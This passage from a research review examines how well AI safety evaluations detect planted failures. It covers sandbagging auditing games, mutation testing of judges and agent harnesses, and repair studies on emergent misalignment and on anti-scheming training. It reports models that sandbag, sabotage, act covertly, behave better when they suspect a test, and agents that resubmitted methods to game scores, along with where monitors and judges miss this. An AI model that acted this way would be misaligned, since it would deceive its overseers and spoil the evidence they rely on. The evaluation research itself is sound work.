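| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in phase one and two of five in phase two. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. In phase one, the team wrongly flagged all three benign models and wrote that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model fit to deploy. The team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because winning required giving sandbagging models at least 90% and benign ones no more than 50%, which rewarded sounding sure.

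The blue team's most revealing mistake was Yew, a copy of a weak model they already knew to be benign, with extra layers that made it look larger without changing what it did. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate, and they were almost certain that Yew was sandbagging. Auditors who don't know the answer can still be misled by wrong expectations.

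The blue team also had good evidence about Cedar in phase one and didn't use it. They had trained deception probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, but the probes also gave false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to overrule their reading of the transcripts. Testing the probes beforehand on a varied set of benign models and models with planted failures would have helped the team decide how much to trust them. The team had done some checks of this kind, which correctly led them to ignore a faulty probe on Oak.

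### Restoring an ability is easier than proving it was hidden

In phase two, the blue team trained models on a single correct demonstration from the test being checked. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team correctly changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles where Oak underperformed, so they wrongly cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. This kind of training restored full performance every time in both sandbagging models.

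But benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the weak reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Even Oak's result is ambiguous, because its password raised its score on the puzzles by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain may have been new skill instead of recovered ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem in their negative control.

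A developer who only wants to know the most a model can do may not need to separate these explanations. Training the model and testing it again gives a safer estimate whichever is correct, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that outside testers often lack the access to train a model, and that perfect demonstrations are hard to write for messy, open-ended tasks.

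The results also depended on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team had only 40 person-hours and no training access. It identified one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and flagged none of the three benign ones. The models in the final game were harder to classify because the red team had designed the sandbagging models to avoid detection and the benign ones to look suspicious. A false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on which benign controls the testers choose.

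Natural sandbagging may be easier or harder to find than the planted kind. The red team trained the planted sandbagging in directly, which may hide it better than a model could by reasoning about when to underperform, but a password lock may be unusually easy to undo. Both sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part. Taylor and colleagues therefore decline to estimate a detection rate.

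### Why did the results differ so much?

| | Anthropic | Treutlein and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failure | One model with a general aim of pleasing reward models | Three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work | Two models that underperformed on tests |
| Concealed? | Yes, trained not to admit its motive | No | Yes, designed to defeat the auditors |
| Controls | No benign model | Two benign models, both more erratic than the production model | Three benign models, some with distracting habits |
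| Auditors | Four teams, three with training data | One person with an automated agent | One team, with training access only in phase two |
| Result | Three of four teams found the objective | Five of five models classified correctly | One of five correct, then two of five |

Audits may catch open misbehaviour and miss concealed misbehaviour, but these three games are weak evidence for that. Three teams found the hidden objective in Anthropic's model, which had been trained to keep it secret, because the training data revealed it. The blue team in the sandbagging game had no access to the data used to train its five models, and might have won easily with it. Concealment, access and the type of failure all changed from one game to the next, so the results can't show which mattered most.

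The samples are also too small to establish a difference in false-positive rates. Bowman wrongly flagged none of two benign models, and the blue team in phase one wrongly flagged three of three. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives *p* = 0.10 for this difference. Both results are compatible with a true rate of 50%.

Larger blind audits would take a lot of staff time. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, auditing the 35 planted failures needed to establish a 90% detection rate would take 1,680 hours, not counting any benign models. LIGO's physicists reduced the staff time they needed by using simulated signals to measure the detection rate and blind injections to test the people. AI developers could similarly run an automated auditor on hundreds of planted failures and use human auditors for a few blind games. This would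 measure the automated auditor's detection rate, not that of the whole audit. In the saboteur study, the agent alone exposed one of three saboteurs, while the agent and Bowman together caught all three.

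## Do judges and test harnesses register planted faults?

In the saboteur study, the automated agent usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts but missed it when it averaged thousands of scores. An evaluation can also miss a failure at any earlier step, from the scenarios to the judge. Programmers face the same problem with software tests, and they have a method for finding what those tests miss.

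### Mutation testing

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced mutation testing in a 1978 article on choosing test data. Programmers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. If every test passes, either the program is correct or the tests are too weak to show that it isn't. A mutation testing tool checks the tests by making many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and running the same tests on every copy. The copies are called mutants, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it.

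Suppose a test harness flags a conversation when the judge's score, a whole number from 1 to 10, is at least 7. The programmer has written two tests, which check that a score of 9 raises a flag and a score of 2 does not.

| Rule in the program | Score of 9 | Score of 2 | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 (original) | flag | no flag | |
| At most 7 | no flag | flag | yes |
| Exactly 7 | no flag | no flag | yes |
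| More than 7 | flag | no flag | no |
| At least 6 | flag | no flag | no |
| More than 6 | flag | no flag | no |

No test could kill the last mutant, because a whole number is more than 6 exactly when it is at least 7. It is an equivalent mutant, a change that alters nothing observable, and shouldn't count as a miss. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}} = \frac{2}{5-1} = 0.5$$

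The other two mutants survived because neither test uses a score near the threshold, which is a real gap. Adding tests for scores of 6 and 7 kills both mutants and raises the mutation score to 1.

A mutation score is the share of faults planted in software that its tests detect. Some planted changes, called equivalent mutants, don't alter the program's behaviour, so no test can detect them. The self-promotion case in Bloom's validation was similar, because the planted instruction added no behaviour to detect. A person usually has to tell equivalent mutants from missed faults, because no program can decide in every case whether two other programs behave identically.

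### Faults in teams of agents

Some AI products consist of several agents that pass work to each other. In one airline example, a triage agent sends customers either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats. Only the seat-changing agent may use the tool that changes seats. If a programmer accidentally lifts that restriction, most customers will still get good answers, and ordinary tests will probably pass.

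Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults of 14 kinds in ten systems like this. They deleted or redirected handoffs between agents, made tools return errors, lifted or added restrictions, and cleared agents' instructions. This gave them 1,084 mutants, which they tested with 29,601 runs of GPT-4.1 mini. Because the model's behaviour varies, they ran each test three times on each version. They counted a mutant as killed if at least two of its three runs differed from the original's usual behaviour under one of three criteria:

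- **Structure:** the agents use different tools, make different handoffs or run into different restrictions.
- **Outcome:** an agent refuses or fails a request that it used to complete, or the order of the steps changes.
- **Safety:** an agent successfully uses a tool that the original system forbids it to use.

The criteria catch different faults. If the question-answering agent's lookup tool starts returning errors, the agent may still call it, so the structure looks the same, but the outcome changes because the agent can no longer answer. If that agent changes a customer's seat, the safety criterion registers the change even when the customer is satisfied.

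| Test suite | Structure | Outcome | Safety | Removed restrictions only (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 | 0.280 |
| Tests of task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 | 0.200 |
| Random tenth of all tests | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 | 0.190 |
| All tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh selected the first three suites by rule from the full set, as simple stand-ins for common practice. The full set scores perfectly by construction, because a mutant counted as killable only if some test in that set killed it. Defining killable this way probably excluded some real faults along with the equivalent mutants. For instance, 18 of the 80 mutants with broken tools dropped out under the outcome criterion, although a tool that returns errors is hardly equivalent to one that works.

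The three smaller suites scored only 0.19 to 0.28 on removed restrictions, their lowest scores for any fault except the random suite's 0.11 on broken tools. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute these low scores to agents seldom attempting a forbidden action even once it is allowed. However, in their set-up an agent needs explicit permission to use a tool, and removing a restriction doesn't grant it. None of the 126 mutants with a removed restriction could make a forbidden call, so the suites were mostly missing a fairly harmless fault.

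The safety column is more worrying because the smaller suites missed between 44% and 60% of the 177 mutants that actually let an agent use a forbidden tool. Of the 403 features the full set tests, 248 are restrictions, and an ordinary customer's request gives an agent no reason to violate one. For each restriction, the full set includes a prompt designed to make the agent break it.

Randomness can also inflate these scores. If a run differs from the usual behaviour one time in five by chance, at least two of three runs will differ about 10% of the time. With five such tests, at least one would "kill" an unchanged copy of the system about 42% of the time. Testing the original against itself would measure this false-positive rate.

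### Following one fault to the score

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software compared recorded actions directly. Most safety evaluations rely on a judge, which gives the evidence further to travel. Suppose a shop's agent must check that a customer is eligible before paying a refund, and testers plant a failure by deleting that rule from its instructions. The score will change only if all of the following happen:

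1. The fault occurs in a test, which requires a scenario where a customer asks for a refund.
2. It affects the agent's behaviour. The agent might check eligibility anyway.
3. The test harness records that the agent paid without checking.
4. The judge receives that part of the record and recognises the failure.
5. The judge's verdict changes the score.

If each step works 90% of the time, only 59% of the planted failures will reach the score, and that figure won't reveal which step to repair. Testers can find out by planting the same failure at different points. The results might look like this:

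| Where the testers plant the failure | What has to work | Detected, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts | Scoring | 50 |
| The text the judge reads | Judge and scoring | 46 |
| The recorded log | Conversion of the log into text, and everything above | 11 |
| The actions of a scripted agent | Recording, and everything above | 11 |
| The real agent's instructions | The scenario and the agent's response to it, and everything above | 8 |

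The big drop comes between the second and third rows, so the software that converts the log into text is losing the evidence. Buying a better judge would not recover it. The comparison is fair only if the failure is equally obvious at every point. If testers write a blatant version into the text the judge reads while the real agent's version is subtle, they may blame the wrong step.

### When the judge gets a blank page

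Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found this kind of loss in a working evaluation that asked judges whether particular steps in an agent's work were wrong. The agents often left the text of a message empty and put their action in a separate field for tool calls, but the software that prepared the judges' files copied only the text. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps reached the judges blank. The evaluation's checks still passed, because they tested only whether the files had changed since the software wrote them.

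The judges' answers didn't reveal the problem either. When nothing followed the blank step, Claude Opus 5 declined to judge any of the 26 blank steps that were actually wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of those 26 (77%), but it also flagged 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct, so the 77% doesn't show that it detected the errors.

The missing text also created a false finding. The evaluation was meant to test whether judges flag more wrong steps when they can read what happened afterwards. With the faulty files, Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 wrong steps without the later events and 17 with them. Its flags on correct steps rose only from 0 to 2, so hindsight seemed to help a lot. After Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls, Opus 5 flagged 20 wrong steps without the later events and 22 with them, and it flagged 2 correct steps in both cases. Most of the apparent benefit of hindsight had come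 from the judge having nothing to read in the version without the later events.

Xia and colleagues then tested the checks by planting faults. Two programs, written separately from the same plan, had reported that the files met all ten of the plan's requirements. In 34 cases, the researchers broke a requirement in a file that both programs read. One program missed two of these faults and the other missed one. Both missed a tool result with no matching call. The plan required calls and results to match one to one, but both programs, despite being written separately, checked only that every call had a result.

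Some of the detections were also less useful than they looked. One program's error message pointed to the broken requirement in only 23 of the 34 cases. In most of the others, the program crashed or reported a different problem. The other program included a comparison that could never fail, because it compared text with itself.

For a further 19 planted faults, Xia and colleagues replaced the judge with a small program that recorded which files it read, so they could test the pipeline without paying for a model. Stopping the run after any failed check blocked 11 of the faults. Rechecking the files just before use blocked four more, and requiring every tool result to match a call blocked another three. The last fault was an outdated script that never ran, so it counts as an equivalent mutant and is excluded from the mutation score, which is 18 out of 18. But the researchers wrote these faults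 knowing how the code worked, and the checks would not have blocked one change that was not among the 19, an alteration to the files' line endings at an earlier stage.

### Judges that read only the reply

Developers often give a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk to measure what such a judge misses. A script handles each case correctly, then a program changes one step, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and replays the rest. The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Four of the six faults leave the final reply unchanged.

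A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B that read only requests and replies could not detect those four faults, because it got the same text for a faulty run as for the correct run from which that run was made. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type, and flagged the matching correct runs equally often. The differences between fault types came from the scenarios. The judge tended to flag replies that announced a refund, including 13 of 17 correct replies announcing a full-price refund, and the faults with the highest flag rates could occur only where a refund was due.

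Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its own correct original:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}$$

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reads only the reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
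| Eight fixed rules, no model | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |

Ranking by detection rate alone would put the useless Llama judge first. Subtracting the overall false-positive rate helps but isn't enough. For the reply-only judge, this subtraction gives 28 points, but the paired difference is 16, because many of the faults came from scenarios in which this judge also often flags correct runs.

The judge that checked every step flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. Mohammadi also tested the effects of the evidence and the instruction separately. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ for these faults was 0.69. When it saw only the reply, telling it to check every step made no difference. The judge therefore needed to see the steps, and telling it to check them helped it use what it saw.

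This judge usually missed one of the six faults, a false promise or claim added to an otherwise correct reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology offering a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The 50 runs used only four different sentences, so the detection rate for this fault could be very different with other wordings.

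Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost without a measurable gain. All three attempts missed 32 of the 42 false claims that the majority verdict missed.

### Judges that misread the evidence

A judge can also reach the wrong verdict when it has all the evidence. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that plants faults in the material a judge reads. It rewrites good answers to break the scoring rules, edits agent transcripts, and makes changes that should not matter, such as adding blank lines. They used it to test four judges on each of four benchmarks.

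One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, tests how agents respond to harmful requests. Each judge scored 16 transcripts edited to break the scoring criteria and 16 edited to meet them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each recognised 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11. Of the transcripts that met the criteria, Gemini scored 12 correctly and the other three judges each scored 15 correctly. Opus seemed to miss more violations and Gemini to raise more false alarms, but the samples are too small to establish either. Even if Opus missed the same two violations as another judge and three more, which is the overlap most favourable to finding a difference, McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.25.

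Planting the violations was difficult. GPT-4o edited the transcripts, but a person had to correct 14 of the 16, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with the editing. Without that review, Dev and colleagues might have blamed the judges for missing violations that were not there.

The other three benchmarks had ten items each. The judges did fairly well on the two that require a yes-or-no verdict and worse on the third, which involves grading school essays from 1 to 6. Gemini gave only 40% of paraphrased essays the expected grade. This measure is harsh because it counts a grade one point off as a complete failure. The judges' grades still correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.90 to 0.96.

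In early runs on AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores often contradicted its written reasoning, so they used Opus 4.5 as the judge instead. A judge with this problem can describe a failure correctly and still leave the evaluation's score unchanged.

Small classifiers are an alternative to large judges that takes less compute. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) used one called Llama Guard 3 1B to score altered versions of a small Llama model. Paul made 38 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Eight came from training the model to prefer harmful answers, and ten came from training on good answers and served as controls. On 330 harmful requests, the classifier recorded compliance in 26.6% of cases for the harmful adapters and 11.2% for the controls.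 The rate it recorded also rose steadily with the amount of harmful training before levelling off.

Paul made another group of adapters by editing the weights directly, without training. These left the model repeating meaningless fragments. Llama Guard classified 99.4% of this output as unsafe, whereas GPT-4o judged none of 300 responses harmful. The adapters met the criterion Paul had set in advance for successfully planted harm, so a tester who never read the output would have recorded a near-perfect detection rate for harm that wasn't there. Including six of these adapters also raised the correlation between how far an adapter's weights had drifted and its harmfulness score from 0.72 to 0.84.

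The classifier also missed some harmful answers. Among the answers from the most heavily trained harmful adapter, GPT-4o found two that refused a request but then offered other help towards the same goal, and one that partly complied. Another 17 misses came from two prompts with an educational or analytical framing, which misled the classifier even with the control adapters. GPT-4o could be wrong too, but its verdicts support the main result. The harmful adapters exceeded the controls by 11.3 percentage points by GPT-4o's count and by 15.4 by Llama Guard's.

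Six adapters trained to be unhelpful scored only 4.1 points above the controls. Harmful requests are the wrong test for unhelpfulness, so this result doesn't count against the classifier.

### Flagging the fault instead of the failure

Some tests plant the fault in an agent's surroundings to see how the agent copes. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline agent tries to change a reservation, and the tool reports success although nothing has changed. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has relied on false information. But a tester can't say that the agent ignored contrary evidence without knowing that it had seen some.

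He and colleagues ran five models on SSCBench's 120 cases, which contain four kinds of false information, for 1,191 runs in total. For each run, they recorded when the agent first saw evidence against the false information and when it first used that information. In the main analysis, agents relied on a false report of success in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had already seen that the reservation was unchanged in 17 of those 101 runs, found out afterwards in 27, and never found out in 57. The 72% rate is a fair measure of how far the false information spread, but agents disregarded evidence they already had in only 12% of those 141 runs.

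GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the tool's report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30. DeepSeek's results show that it didn't check, but not what it would have done with the evidence. The results also depended on small details of the set-up. Removing a cue to look at the reservation again raised the number of runs in which agents relied on the false report from 76 to 115 out of 115.

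He and colleagues also tested whether automated methods could tell when an agent had relied on false information, using human readings of 120 runs with planted faults and 40 clean runs. A judge model that was told the planted fault flagged 5 of the 32 clean runs on which it gave a verdict. It also flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent met the false information but did not rely on it. A second method, which checked for violations of patterns found in clean databases, flagged none of the 40 clean runs but flagged 29 of the 32 runs in which the agent had avoided the mistake.

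The second method mostly detected the planted fault, not whether the agent had failed. Its false-positive rate would have been 0% if clean runs were the only negative controls, but it was 91% among agents that avoided the mistake. Testers who plant faults in an agent's surroundings therefore also need negative controls in which the fault is present and the agent handles it well.

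## Does the score respond when a failure is repaired?

The tests described so far mostly make something worse and check whether the score changes. But developers usually use evaluations to check for improvement, so they retrain a model, see its score improve and conclude that it has become safer. An evaluation that catches every planted failure can still mislead them, because a score can improve for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour being tested.

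A model can pass a prompt about antibiotics by correcting the user's false claim. It can also pass by refusing to answer, by having been trained on similar prompts, or by recognising the test and behaving well only during it. To find out which happened, evaluators need a repair, which is a change known on independent grounds to remove or reduce the failure. Testing the repaired model shows whether the score recovers and, with some extra measurements, whether it recovers because the model stopped flattering people.

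### Baseline, planted failure, repair

In a reversal design, testers score the baseline model, plant a failure and score the model again, then repair the failure and score the model a third time. The table gives invented pass rates for the sycophancy test under six explanations. The last two columns show how often people reading the model's answers to new scenarios find no sycophancy, and how often the model avoids sycophancy in real use. Testers often lack these two measurements.

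| What happened | Baseline | Failure planted | After repair | New scenarios after repair | Real use after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and the repair both work | 97% | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The test can't detect sycophancy | 97% | 97% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| The repair failed | 97% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The planting also garbled the model's answers, and the repair removed only the sycophancy | 97% | 60% | 60% | 95% | 95% |
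| The repair taught the model this test's prompts | 97% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| The repaired model behaves well only when it recognises a test | 97% | 60% | 95% | 95% | 60% |

The basic design produces the same three scores whether the repair worked, taught the model the test prompts, or taught it to behave well only during tests. New scenarios expose a model that learned the prompts, but not one that recognises tests, because the new scenarios are also tests.

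Testers also need a sham repair, which is the same amount of further training on unrelated material. Failures planted by fine-tuning can be shallow, so even unrelated training might remove them. If the sham repair restores the score as well as the real one does, the content of the real repair probably didn't matter.

The three scores from a reversal can test either the evaluation or the repair, but not both. A score that stays low after the repair is evidence against the evaluation if testers already know that the repair works, and against the repair if they already trust the evaluation.

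Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) reports an early case of a score recovering after a repair. Anthropic trained a model to sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities, which cut its performance to 36.1% of normal. Safety training then raised it to 95.6%, recovering about 93% of the loss. Anthropic wanted to know whether sandbagging could survive this training, so it tested the repair and assumed that the evaluation worked. That assumption is more reasonable for sandbagging than for sycophancy, because a model can't answer hard questions correctly just by recognising a test. Performance stopped just short of its original level, which looks more like a hidden ability returning than a new skill learned in training, though the second is possible.

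### Models made harmful and then repaired

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used both a known failure and a known fix on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They planted emergent misalignment by fine-tuning each size on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. To repair the models, they fine-tuned them again on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code.

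They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the results use a judge's score for the most harmful answer. They also asked the models to describe themselves and to say what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. Some of these questions were indirect. For example, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German. The table shows scores averaged across the three model sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

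| Measure | Baseline | Wrong trivia | Trivia, repaired | Insecure code | Code, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated preference for harm | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings of harmfulness rose after the failure was planted and fell after the repair. In the trivia models, the self-ratings overstated the repair, going 80% of the way back to the baseline while the harmfulness of the answers went only 44% of the way. In the code models, the corresponding figures were 38% and 47%, so the self-ratings did not overstate the repair.

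The smallest trivia model shows the problem most clearly. Its stated preference for harm rose from 0 to 0.82 after the failure was planted and dropped to 0.03 after the repair, but the harmfulness of its answers fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. A preference questionnaire would have done very well in an ordinary planted-failure check, because it easily separated the misaligned model from the baseline. Evaluators who relied on it after the repair would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

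Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The harmfulness measure takes the worst of ten answers, so it is very sensitive to any remaining misbehaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, at least one of its ten answers will be harmful for 97% of prompts. Cutting the rate to 10% only lowers that figure to 65%. The self-ratings may therefore be closer to the models' typical behaviour than they appear in the table.

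The repair's effect also varied a lot between models. It was strongest in the largest model, where the trivia version's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. In the smallest code model, harmfulness went from 0.21 to 0.23, not a significant change. A repair therefore needs a manipulation check as much as a planted failure does. Without one, testers may blame the harmfulness test for missing an improvement that never happened.

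Across 15 models, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, but a low self-rating doesn't guarantee that a model is harmless. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend self-reports only as a supplement to behavioural tests, since a model capable of strategic deception might give false ones.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempted repairs

Researchers can also repair failures that a model already has, instead of planting them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this. For each of ten failures, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the scores.

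Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the old score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark. They combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which lowers the result when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved gets zero. They also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents.

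| Failure | Benchmarks the agents tried to improve | Hidden benchmark | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Tests of revealed and world-affecting rewards; rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 96% |
| Deception | MASK, three parts | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection; Tensor Trust, two parts | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench; JailbreakBench, two parts | StrongREJECT | 67% |
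| Social bias | Reference letters; biographies; racial stereotypes | Two-person scenes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde; PrivaCI-Bench; PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench, European privacy law | 57% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, power and harm; InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth; LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench; stated confidence; AbstentionBench | SciQ | 39% |
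| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, two parts; ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |

The agents reduced all ten failures, but for sycophancy the best method left about three-quarters of the gap open.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the combined score and passed a check on the model's general abilities.

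Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and humans' results as directly comparable, because the humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents also kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 were equally good, the highest score would average about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure averages only the best method from each run, while the humans' figure averages all six proposals.

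The comparison matters here mainly because it shows how hard the agents searched. A weakness in a benchmark is much more likely to turn up in 150 attempts guided by the score than in one unguided attempt.

### Improvements that stay on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against methods that raised the score without changing the behaviour. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before each method ran, and another searched the records afterwards for cheating, which it found in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

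The stronger evidence comes from tests whose scores the agents weren't trying to improve. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues also audited selected methods with Petri, using new scenarios and conversations of up to five turns. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on larger models.

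To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, the researchers had one team of agents work on prompt injection with Open-Prompt-Injection as its only score. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two parts of Tensor Trust, which the team had not used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so performance on one of them got worse. A similar experiment with jailbreaks used three teams, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

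In the prompt-injection case, the same narrow method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark. A tester who had confirmed the repair on InjecAgent alone would have concluded that it generalised well. One held-out test is therefore weak confirmation, especially when it resembles the original. Some of the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones, such as other games from the same collection, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism. The hidden deception benchmark, for example, checks whether a model still lies under pressure and is not meant to show whether it will lie when told to.

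Confirming a repair by another method can reveal problems that new test items would miss. New scenarios scored by the same judge share that judge's blind spots, and new multiple-choice questions share the limits of multiple choice. For deception, an audit made of conversations disagreed with the benchmarks. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. The method with the lowest positive benchmark score made the model significantly worse, at 8.1. A method near the middle of the benchmark ranking brought the score down to 5.4, lower than the 5.7 from the top-ranked method.

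A small rise in the benchmark score therefore came with more deception in conversation, and moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no measurable benefit. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with nearly all the improvement in the lower half of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful or the small models had reached their limit.

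The repairs also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions, but the check on general abilities was too weak to establish this. The check could reliably reject a method only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every model passed. If the repairs had no effect on this ability and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The runs aren't fully independent, because several started from the same model, but some loss still seems likely.

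In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Here the agents used Petri to score their attempts, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more signs of recognising the audit. Both precautions are sensible, since a model can easily seem repaired by refusing everything, but the second can miss a model that recognises the test without showing it.

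All of this work depends on having benchmarks for the failure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no agent doing the research tries to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

### A thirtyfold drop and a model that suspects a test

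In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published the best-known case of a repair that raised this problem. To stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against scheming before acting. The training used about 950 artificial situations that tempted the models to break rules in secret. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, which included many situations unlike those in training.

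| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions being tested, before | Mentions being tested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, but they also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The models could therefore have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being tested.

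To test whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing the suspicion of a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It shows that awareness reduces covert actions, but not how much of the thirtyfold drop awareness caused. The starting rates in these experiments are far above 0.4%, so they don't describe the trained models' average behaviour.

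If the rates in the table come from the same conversations, they put a rough upper limit on how much of the fall in covert action could come from test awareness that the models stated. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of cases. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of them without that awareness, this would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which its rate of covert action fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. Most of the fall in o3 therefore can't come from stated awareness. The rates don't limit how much unstated awareness could explain, and editing the written reasoning may not remove that awareness.

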